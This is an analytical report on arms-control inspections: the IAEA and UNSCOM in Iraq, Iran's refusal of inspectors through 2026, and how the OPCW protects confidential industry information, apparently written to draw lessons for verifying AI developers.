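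The Senate committee printed another rebuttal under the title "IAEA comments", although American officials evidently wrote it and then showed it to the agency. The officials corrected Richter by pointing out that Iraq's agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of two French reactors, including some unannounced visits, so three visits a year was the IAEA's practice and not a legal limit. They also defended states' right to refuse inspectors, writing that it had helped persuade states to accept safeguards and that the mix of nationalities among inspectors made collusion with governments extremely unlikely. But the inspectors in Iraq had come from only two countries, both in the same alliance.

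Later evidence confirmed Richter's warning about what inspectors could not see. The former inspectors PNNL interviewed said that every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had begun at Tuwaitha, the site the IAEA visited. Meanwhile, the agency certified each year that it had found no sign of diversion. Iraq even made six grams of plutonium in a reactor that inspectors visited. According to the Los Angeles Times, no inspector reported it, because the agency had told them to worry only about amounts above eight kilograms.

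The evidence on his other claims is weaker. Nobody could test whether Iraq would have got plutonium out of Osirak unnoticed, because Israel destroyed the reactor before it started up. The programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 relied mainly on enriching uranium instead. That programme also doesn't prove that Iraq already wanted a bomb when Richter wrote his report. James Akins, a former American ambassador to Saudi Arabia, told the same Senate committee that the Israeli raid had made Iraq determined to get one.

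### Would different inspectors have found more?

An American inspector at Tuwaitha in the 1980s would have had access to the same four places, with the same advance notice and the same list of declared material. So most of the obstacles Richter described would have remained even if Iraq had accepted every inspector the IAEA proposed.

One visit gives a little direct evidence. In November 1981 a French inspector and a Soviet inspector went to Tuwaitha and found 39 fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Gruemm reports that this matched the results of earlier inspections. But the visit was a weak test, because the main reactor was in ruins and the two inspectors were still mostly checking material that Iraq had declared.

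Richter thought nationality mattered because an inspector would consider how a bad report might affect relations between Iraq and the inspector's own country. This is plausible, but he gave no example of a Soviet or Hungarian inspector who had held something back.

Iraq's choice of inspectors could also have made it less likely that anyone would notice a clue outside the official checks. Herbert Kouts, a nuclear scientist who testified alongside Richter, said a trained observer would look for things such as heavy containers for moving radioactive material. An inspector friendly to Iraq might ignore them. But even a suspicious inspector would have needed support from the IAEA, which could demand a special inspection but rarely did. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agency had made about six in twenty years, all to recheck the amount of fuel at known sites.

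After the war, Hans Blix, by then Director General, told the newspaper that his inspectors had lacked information about where to look. Leslie Thorne, a veteran British inspector, thought the deeper problem was that nobody had designed the system to find a secret programme. Neither of them blamed the inspectors' nationality. The veto probably made a weak system somewhat weaker, but the inspectors' narrow powers are enough to explain most of what they missed.

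### Inspectors whom Iraq could not refuse

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to enforce this. A new IAEA group called the Action Team handled the nuclear work with UNSCOM's support. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq had no control over the inspectors' nationality, their equipment or the length of their visits. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time and question anyone. Kelley was a deputy leader of the Action Team, on loan from an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

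The first nuclear team arrived in mid-May 1991. Dimitri Perricos, who directed its operations, wanted to staff it mainly with the IAEA's own inspectors because they were already trained to work together. At Tuwaitha, the team went behind the earth banks and found huge magnets, which the Iraqis said were for physics experiments. At Tarmiya, the inspectors photographed large halls with heavy electrical equipment but could not tell what they were for. A veteran of the American wartime bomb project later recognised the layout from the photographs. Iraq had planned to use magnets to enrich uranium to about 5% in one hall and further in the other.

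Iraqi soldiers fired at the second team while it was chasing a lorry, but the inspectors photographed the lorry's load, which was one of the magnets. When the third team arrived in July, Iraq admitted in a new declaration what Tarmiya was for. On a later visit, inspectors found a document describing the weapons programme.

Inspectors went on to find tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and many secret facilities, and destroyed or removed what they found. According to testimony to the US Congress in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, UNSCOM destroyed more than 1,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons. Reviewing a history of the nuclear inspections, Hymans (2014) concludes that inspections and economic sanctions together reduced Iraq's nuclear programme to nothing.

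It is hard to say how much of this success came from ending Iraq's veto, because so much else changed at the same time. The inspectors had new powers, Western intelligence to guide them and the threat of force behind them. They also had far more time. Kelley roughly estimates 3,000 person-days of inspection in Iraq between 1991 and 1995, or about 600 a year, compared with the six that one inspector had earlier provided in three two-day visits.

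IAEA inspectors began finding things as soon as they could go where they liked, which suggests that their powers mattered more than their nationality. But they needed specialists to interpret what they found, and many of those specialists came from the countries that Iraq had kept out. The IAEA had no centrifuge experts of its own, for example, so it borrowed them from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Some of these experts already knew the serial numbers of the machines they were looking for.

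A veto over these people would have done much more damage in 1991 than in 1981, because a centrifuge expert could identify a secret factory under the new rules but would have spent the visit counting reactor fuel under the old ones. An inspected party can gain more by refusing the right person when inspectors have wider powers.

### Intelligence in both directions

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. The Action Team used IAEA employees for much of its work, but according to Kelley, nearly all its American inspectors came from the intelligence branches of the US Department of Energy. Before entering Iraq, inspectors spent several days at "Gateway", a facility in Bahrain staffed by Western intelligence officers. Everyone received a general briefing there, and some American and British inspectors learned in detail what to look for and where.

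This intelligence was very useful, though it was sometimes wrong. After rumours that Iraq was using a huge dam near Mosul to hide nuclear construction, the Action Team brought in an American dam engineer, who found nothing suspicious.

Inspectors also stopped at Gateway on the way home, and Western officers debriefed them. By the mid-1990s, Iraq was complaining that the United States was using UNSCOM to spy on matters unrelated to banned weapons, including President Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. American officials denied it for years, but The Intercept concludes that the complaint was true.

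The best evidence concerns Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The Intercept, citing the *Washington Post* and the US Air Force, reports that the United States used UNSCOM's data to choose targets, many of which were unrelated to banned weapons. The Air Force's confirmation makes the report hard to dispute.

Other allegations depend mostly on Scott Ritter, an American who resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998. He said that CIA officers on an early inspection team recorded the positions of military factories that American missiles later hit, and that the United States tried to use UNSCOM in a plot to overthrow Saddam Hussein in 1996. Ritter was in a position to know a good deal, but he had fallen out with the American government. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-U.N. Inspector Assails U.S. Policy* reports that he accused the government of having an inspection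 called off to avoid a confrontation with Iraq. If he was right, the United States influenced when UNSCOM inspected and also used what the inspectors learned.

The spying also made Iraq's behaviour harder to interpret. One of President Clinton's reasons for ordering the 1998 bombing was that Iraq had kept inspectors out of the ruling party's headquarters. The CIA later found that Saddam Hussein had been inside and did not want the inspectors to know where he was. Refusing access is normally a possible sign of cheating, but it is much weaker evidence when the inspected party has good reason to fear that the inspectors are helping an enemy.

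UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq shortly before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let it return, as the Washington Institute recounts. Spying was only one cause, since Iraq had lied about its weapons and obstructed inspections from the beginning, and it wanted sanctions to end. But the intelligence work gave Iraq a legitimate complaint and made UNSCOM hard for other governments to defend.

### UN employees in place of borrowed staff

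In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix came out of retirement to lead. UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's right to immediate access anywhere in Iraq, and Iraq did not regain its veto over inspectors. The main change was who employed the inspectors.

| | Routine IAEA inspections before 1991 | UNSCOM and the Action Team, 1991–1998 | UNMOVIC, as planned in 2000 |
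|---|---|---|---|
| Could Iraq refuse an inspector? | Yes | No | No |
| Who employed the inspectors? | The IAEA | Mostly governments at UNSCOM; the IAEA and governments at the Action Team | The United Nations, with rare exceptions |
| Where could they go? | Four places at Tuwaitha | Anywhere | Anywhere |

The United Nations (2000) organisational plan made most UNMOVIC staff UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which protects their independence from governments much as the IAEA Statute does for IAEA staff. Specialists who joined for a single inspection would take UNMOVIC's training and then sign a UN contract. UNMOVIC could still accept experts paid by someone else, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

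Former UNSCOM staff could compete for jobs at UNMOVIC through open recruitment. Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that Blix said he wanted to keep some of their experience but would require complete allegiance to UNMOVIC and the United Nations. Governments lost much of their control over recruitment. In 2002 a British minister told the UK Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to notify Britain when it planned to hire a British citizen.

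As at the IAEA, governments could also learn secrets from official reports. Kelley notes that the Action Team's findings, including daily reports and photographs, routinely went to the five permanent members of the Security Council. As one of the five, the United States would have learned a great deal about Iraqi sites even if no inspector had worked for it. UNMOVIC therefore limited sensitive information to staff who needed it. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but were not supposed to get any back.

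Iraq at first refused to readmit inspectors despite the new staffing rule, mainly because it objected to the terms for lifting sanctions. A UN contract also could not guarantee an inspector's loyalty. Richter was an IAEA employee, under a very similar ban on outside instructions, when he sent his report to the American mission in 1980.

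## Iran, 2007 to 2026: withdrawn inspectors and accusations of leaks

Iran has had a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, so it can reject any inspector without giving a reason. It rejected inspectors in 2007, 2010 and 2023, each time during a dispute with Western governments over its nuclear programme. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped most inspections. At the end of 2026 the IAEA could not say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

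The dispute is mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and weapons use about 90%. By 2025 Iran was enriching to 60%. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but Western governments suspect it had a secret weapons programme until 2003. The IAEA has spent years asking about uranium traces that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared.

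### Three rounds of refusals

In January 2007, a few weeks after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme, Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw some inspectors. In *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, Fleming (2007) called the details confidential between the agency and Iran, and did not give the inspectors' number or nationalities, or the reason for the request. She added that enough inspectors remained to do the work. The Director General therefore had no grounds to refer the matter to the Board.

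On 10 June 2010, the day after the Security Council added more sanctions, the IAEA received a letter from Iran objecting to two inspectors. In a short public reply, *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the agency expressed full confidence in both and insisted that its latest report on Iran was "fully accurate". This defence suggests that Iran had complained about the inspectors' contributions to the report. The IAEA again did not give the inspectors' nationalities.

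The withdrawals of September 2023 were more serious. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced that Iran had withdrawn its consent to several inspectors, shortly after removing another. The IAEA had lost about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology".

Iran's Foreign Ministry said it removed the inspectors in response to the "misuse" of the IAEA's Board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, according to Axios' *IAEA: Iran expels several inspectors*. Earlier that week, the four governments had condemned Iran for not answering the IAEA's questions and threatened a new resolution. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) later described those removed as "a mere handful of inspectors from three European states", meaning Britain, France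 and Germany. Iran argued that it could not fully trust inspectors from countries that had acted against it on the Board. It did not accuse any individual inspector of wrongdoing.

Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but said it affected in "a direct and severe way" the agency's ability to inspect. He called it disproportionate and unprecedented. In the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Foreign Office, 2023), the four Western governments demanded an immediate reversal. The Board made the same request in June 2024 (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had used a right that the agreement gave it, so the Board had no breach to punish. A year later Iran was still defending the withdrawals, though it said it was ready to accept new inspectors.

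### Why losing a few specialists mattered

Iran answered that the IAEA had plenty of inspectors left. In a 2025 note, it counted 125 in the agency's Iran office and put the inspection work in Iran in 2024 at 1,260 person-days, an average of three or four inspectors a day. The IAEA could clearly do without a handful of people for routine jobs such as checking seals and counting containers.

Inspecting an enrichment plant takes more judgement. Operators pass uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which enriches it slightly, and they can enrich it further by changing how the chains connect. A new inspector can weigh the gas cylinders and take samples, but one who has known the plant for years is more likely to notice that a pipe has moved, or that the output looks too low for the number of machines running.

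The IAEA cannot easily replace enrichment experts, because few countries have an enrichment industry that can train them. In Iraq in 1991 it had to borrow its centrifuge experts from a few Western governments. A state that refuses British, French and German inspectors for political reasons therefore also removes much of the available expertise, whether or not it means to.

The harm is hard to measure because nobody can list what the excluded specialists would have noticed. Grossi gave no example of anything inspectors had missed. Iran points out that the IAEA still concluded that the country's declared material had remained in peaceful use in 2024, but that conclusion does not cover undeclared material.

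### Leaked reports

Iran's best-documented complaint is that confidential IAEA reports reach the press, because journalists openly say they have seen them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report on the day the IAEA issued it. Outsiders cannot tell who leaked it. The IAEA sends these reports to its member states, so the source could be a diplomat from any of them rather than someone at the agency.

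These leaks often reveal little that would have stayed secret for long. The IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is dated 4 June and marked "For official use only", but the Board released it to the public on 10 June.

A more serious breach came in 2015, when the Associated Press obtained a leaked private arrangement between Iran and the IAEA for checking Parchin, a military site. According to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*, Iranian experts would collect the soil samples, photographs and video using Iranian equipment. The leak gave critics a reason to say Iran was inspecting itself. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA to "exercise utmost vigilance" over confidential information.

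A later ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised legal action over another leaked report (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). Such a case would be hard to win because Iran would have to show who leaked the report.

### Accusations of spying

Iran also accuses the IAEA of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists and details of nuclear sites. This charge is much more serious, because Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists and bombed the sites. Public evidence does not establish that the IAEA did this. In its 2025 note, Iran complains at length about information that Israel gave the IAEA, which the agency used to question Iran about undeclared sites. If Israel could supply such details, it clearly had good sources of its own.

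Contact between the IAEA and intelligence services still gives Iran a reason for suspicion. Tariq Rauf, a former senior IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that some states give the agency intelligence on condition that it isn't shared with the accused country. He thought this had helped to politicise safeguards, because the IAEA cannot independently verify the intelligence and the accused state isn't allowed to see it. But he denied that IAEA reports were the basis for the attacks on Iran. Rauf was defending his former employer, though he also criticised it.

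In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of Iran's parliament, claimed that Iranian guards found microchips in inspectors' shoes every time they visited a nuclear site. He also said that Grossi had passed Iranian data to Western states. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) reports no evidence for either claim. The claim about the shoes is particularly hard to believe because less than six weeks earlier Iran had sent the IAEA a long list of complaints, in which it defended its decision to remove inspectors but did not mention microchips. Nabavian asked how else the world could have learned about the enrichment plant at Natanz, but an Iranian opposition group had revealed it in 2002, before IAEA inspectors first went there.

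In May 2025 the IAEA in turn reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, which it said raised serious concerns about Iran's willingness to cooperate. Iran called the passage slander, said the agency had offered no proof, and demanded a retraction. However, a Wikipedia article, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, links such disclosures to years of work by Iran's intelligence ministry. If that is right, Iran's denial is not credible. Iran could have learned from internal documents what inspectors already knew and what they were likely to ask next. An auditor's working papers therefore need protection from the audited party as well as from that party's rivals.

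Iran's strongest argument about confidentiality is that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would learn what inspectors found even without spies or leaks. In a statement to member states in November 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said that the United States would "inevitably be informed" and that there was no guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks.

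The IAEA's June 2026 report gives the weight of Iran's uranium at each enrichment level and identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the most highly enriched material. It also mentions regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, which the agency had seen in commercial satellite images. An attacker would find all of this useful, and the IAEA broke no rule by reporting it.

### The 2025 strikes and the suspension

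On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, so the visit never took place. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

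Iran's parliament approved a bill to suspend cooperation with the IAEA less than a day into the ceasefire, and the president signed it on 2 July. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's reasons were the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name in the remarks the agency later quoted.

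The IAEA (2025) reported that, under the law, cooperation can resume only when the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, decides that certain conditions are met. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, lists them as physical security for nuclear sites, respect for what Iran considers its right to enrich uranium, and an end to resolutions that Iran regards as political. Only the first concerns protecting sites or people. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

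Inspectors began to return in August 2025, when Iran's security council let them oversee refuelling at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to IRNA's *IAEA inspectors' return to Iran approved by Supreme National Security Council* (2025). On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at Karun. They had not visited any of the bombed sites.

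Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the same day the IAEA Board passed a resolution urging it to account for its enriched uranium. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted the cancellation. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that, according to Grossi, required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until the two sides reached a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports. Fighting soon resumed, and no final deal followed.

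### Where inspectors could go by December 2026

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have reached only Bushehr.

| Facilities | June 2025 to February 2026 | March to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | No access | No access |
| Khondab research reactor, bombed while under construction | No access | No access |
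| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | No access; exact location unknown | No access; exact location unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant (counted as three facilities) | Inspected | Inspected in June, and again in the quarter before the November Board meeting |
| Ten other undamaged facilities, such as the Tehran research reactor | All visited at least once, except Karun | No access |

Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (7 December 2026) reported Iran's nuclear chief as saying that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country. This is compatible with the visits to Bushehr, since inspectors can leave when their work is done.

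The bombed sites matter most because of the uranium they may hold. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started, and had verified all but 8 kilograms. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites Grossi's warning that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels, but inspectors have not been able to check. If they returned now, they would have to account for a year and a half in which Iran could have moved the material.

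### Was Iran protecting secrets or bargaining?

Before 2025, Iran seems to have refused inspectors mainly as retaliation. The refusals of 2007 and 2010 followed new sanctions. The withdrawals of 2023 followed the threat of a resolution, and Iran explained them as a response to Western conduct in the Board. Removing a few inspectors would also have done little to stop leaks, because the agency's reports would still have gone to governments.

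Iran has used other kinds of cooperation in the same way. It accepted extra monitoring under a 2015 deal that lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that after the Board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60% enriched uranium.

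Iran's distrust may still have been sincere. The United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to choose bombing targets in Iraq, and Iran had reason to fear the same. That fear became much more plausible once the bombing of Iran began. It is a good explanation for Iran's refusal to say where its most highly enriched uranium is, since a truthful answer could bring another attack.

Iran's official argument is broader. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that safe access to the attacked facilities was "materially impossible". He relied on two rules of treaty law that let a state suspend an obligation if events make it impossible to perform or if circumstances change fundamentally. He also noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors because of the danger. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*,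 replied for the four Western governments. They accepted that safety had affected inspections, but said the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason for inspectors to stay away from the damaged sites now.

Danger does not explain very well which sites Iran let inspectors visit. In March and April 2026 Iran notified the IAEA four times of attacks on the Bushehr site, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. It still admitted inspectors there in June, while keeping them out of undamaged facilities they had visited a few months earlier. The IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant at an office in Tehran rather than at the plant, but Iran did not agree. Fear of revealing the plant's location could explain that refusal, but the location of the Tehran research reactor is publicly known.

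President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Stimson Center's analyst sees the suspension as both a defence against attack and a bargaining chip, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Iran can sincerely fear that inspections will help its enemies and still demand major concessions for allowing them.

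### Why the Board could not restore access

The Board used most of its formal powers. It declared Iranian cooperation "essential and urgent", found Iran in breach, and found that the IAEA could no longer verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding Iran in breach, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Farrey said the Board had waited to give Iran more chances to comply.

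The Security Council is unlikely to act. Russia and China, which can each veto its decisions, voted against the referral and joined Iran in condemning it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that at a Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access. By the November Board meeting, inspectors had still seen only Bushehr.

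Even a united Security Council would have had little left to threaten, because Iran already faced most of the measures that other governments could take against it. UN sanctions had returned in 2025, after talks on restoring the 2015 deal failed. By September 2026 the United States was also at war with Iran and blockading its ports. Iran wanted security and relief from sanctions in return for access, and the IAEA could offer neither.

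Iran also used the Board's resolutions as occasions to retaliate, for example by cancelling the Cairo agreement. But if the Board had passed no resolutions, other states might have concluded that they could shut inspectors out without consequence. The agreement might not have survived even without a resolution. In the ten weeks it lasted, Iran did not open any of the bombed sites.

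## Trade secrets in chemical weapons inspections and the failed biological weapons protocol

Chemical weapons inspectors spend most of their time at factories that make legal products, such as pesticides, plastics and medicines. Most of these factories belong to private companies, which, like AI developers, have trade secrets to protect. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states.

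Governments also tried to set up inspections for biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft agreement. One of its stated reasons was the risk to the secrets of American companies.

### How a state can refuse a chemical inspector

The OPCW sends every member state a list of its inspectors, with their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it, with or without giving a reason. Any inspector it does not refuse counts as accepted, so a state cannot keep inspectors out by failing to reply, whereas under the IAEA's standard agreement it can.

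A state can object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone named on the team. Suppose a state objects on 1 March to a nerve agent specialist who asked awkward questions on the last visit. The specialist remains eligible until 31 March, so if the OPCW announces on 10 March that the specialist will arrive on the 14th, the state has to admit them.

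These limits prevent a state from rejecting the best expert once it learns who is coming. A state can still refuse that expert months earlier, but it must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If refusals hamper the OPCW's work, the Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the organisation.

Companies have no right to refuse an inspector themselves. If a chemical company learns that an inspector used to work for a competitor, it has to persuade its government to object before the OPCW announces a visit.

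### How the OPCW protects a company's secrets

Much of the protection comes from another part of the treaty, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could harm that state or the working of the convention. The OPCW then assigns it a sensitivity level, which determines how staff must handle it.

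States can use this power broadly. Eight countries have declared that they had chemical weapons, but in its report on 2024 the OPCW (2025) names only seven. It calls the eighth "a State Party" because that country asked for its name to be treated as "highly protected information".

OPCW employees may see a confidential file only if they need it for their work. The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about that state. Inspectors can leave plans and photographs locked up at the factory, and the OPCW stores data in a form that does not identify the site when possible.

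Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex separately bans them from disclosing confidential information, with no time limit after they leave. A chemist who revealed a company's process six years after leaving would break the convention's rules but not the secrecy agreement.

At the factory, the state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. It may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect them, much as under the IAEA's managed access, provided it still demonstrates that it is complying with the convention. Several smaller rules control what inspectors can take away:

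- Representatives of the state or the factory take the photographs, and the inspectors check that each one shows what they asked for.
- A government representative attends interviews with factory staff and can object to questions as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the state receives the question in writing.
- Inspectors may not record information that they come across by chance and that has nothing to do with compliance.

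A state can protect a secret this way, but the inspectors may record its refusal to answer, and any explanation, in their report.

The inspectors finish their report within ten days. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspected state can add comments but has no right to rewrite the findings. The report stays confidential, so the public normally sees only general information about inspections. The OPCW can publish more about a state if that state agrees.

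The Director-General must investigate promptly if a state alleges a leak or there are sufficient signs of one. The Director-General can discipline the employee responsible and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable formula cannot count on compensation from the organisation. If a leak leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, the case goes to a special commission. The OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) records that member states elected the commission's twenty members for two-year terms. The commission meets every year and practises on mock cases.

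### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

The chemical inspectors also have a tool that can answer a narrow question without revealing much else. Suppose a company makes a flame retardant by a secret process, and the inspectors want to know whether a tank holds a nerve agent or one of its ingredients. They could proceed as follows:

1. A factory employee takes a sample while the inspectors watch, and keeps a duplicate.
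2. The inspectors run the sample through their own instrument, which separates the substances in it and records a characteristic pattern for each.
3. Software compares those patterns with the OPCW's database, which had patterns of this kind for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.
4. The software displays any matches and nothing else.

The inspectors learn of a substance only if the instrument detects it and it is in the database. Suppose the sample contains twelve substances, including an unusual solvent that gives the company its advantage. If none of the twelve is in the database, the inspectors see an empty result and do not learn what the solvent is or how much of it the company uses.

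The instrument's raw data records all twelve substances, so the company is protected only if the inspectors cannot look at that data or take it with them. The convention allows this, since the OPCW and a state can agree in advance how inspectors will take samples and use their instruments at a particular site.

Inspectors can also send samples to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary. At least two laboratories must analyse each sample, which makes the result more reliable but gives more people a chance to study the recipe. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States should go to a laboratory abroad.

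A match does not prove a violation, because many of the chemicals have legal uses. In November 2018 inspectors at a Syrian research centre detected a substance that can form when a nerve agent breaks down. The OPCW found Syria's explanation insufficient and was still asking about the substance four years later. A negative result applies only to the sample tested, and the company might have cleaned the tank the week before.

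Inspectors rarely use this test at factories. They took samples in 11 of 241 industry inspections in 2015, in none during 2021 and 2022, and in 6 of 200 in 2024. On most visits they rely on records, interviews and what they can see of the plant. The possibility of a test may still discourage cheating, but most of the OPCW's experience with trade secrets comes from less revealing methods.

### What the OPCW's record covers

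The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). Adding the figures for later years brings the total to more than 4,800 by October 2025. By then, inspectors had made 154 of the 200 visits planned for that year, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

In 2024 the inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance at the factories they visited. They found issues that needed further attention at 11 sites, and after 108 inspections they recommended adding information to the declaration. Three factories turned out not to qualify for inspection, because of mistakes in their governments' declarations.

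About 4,400 of the roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection make none of the chemicals listed in the convention, but have equipment that could be converted to make weapons. Inspectors visited 137 of these sites in 2024. At that rate, it would take about 32 years to visit them all once.

The OPCW's record on confidentiality is fairly reassuring. Its *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) counted 40 incidents between late 2018 and October 2022, including 17 in 2020, when the pandemic moved much communication online. Almost all involved governments sending confidential material in ways that broke the rules. Such errors rose to 25 in 2023 and fell to 10 in 2024, after the OPCW gave officials more training.

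Outsiders who might steal inspectors' files may be a greater danger to companies than the inspectors themselves. The OPCW reports sophisticated cyberattacks aimed at its staff, and somebody broke into its headquarters in December 2021. It keeps its most sensitive information on a network with no internet connection.

The convention's most intrusive tool is the "challenge inspection". Any member state can request one of a place in another member state, even an undeclared one, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2022, and none did so in 2024.

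Governments have had reasons to request a challenge inspection. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and its government then spent years misleading the OPCW about the extent of its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW investigated through special missions instead, and visited several undeclared sites after that government fell in December 2024. A state might avoid requesting a challenge inspection because it fears an embarrassing mistake or a retaliatory request to inspect its own sites. Without a challenge inspection to test them, nobody knows how well the rules would protect a company during a short-notice search by inspectors who suspect a crime.

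Member states can also weaken inspections by not paying their dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it created no body to inspect its members. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme. In 1995 a group of member states began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories and admit international visitors.

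The negotiators borrowed heavily from the chemical convention's confidentiality rules and made some of them stricter. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft as it stood in early 2000.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft biological protocol, early 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal secrecy agreement after leaving | Five years | No time limit |
| State's say over staff who would read its files | State receives 30 days' notice | State could refuse within 30 days |
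| Log of who opens confidential files | No specific rule in the Confidentiality Annex | Kept for ten years |
| Staff interviews, talks and articles | No specific rule in the Confidentiality Annex | Needed the Director-General's approval |
| Legal immunity after a leak | Director-General may waive it in serious cases | Possible waiver for staff; no agreement yet on the Director-General or the organisation |

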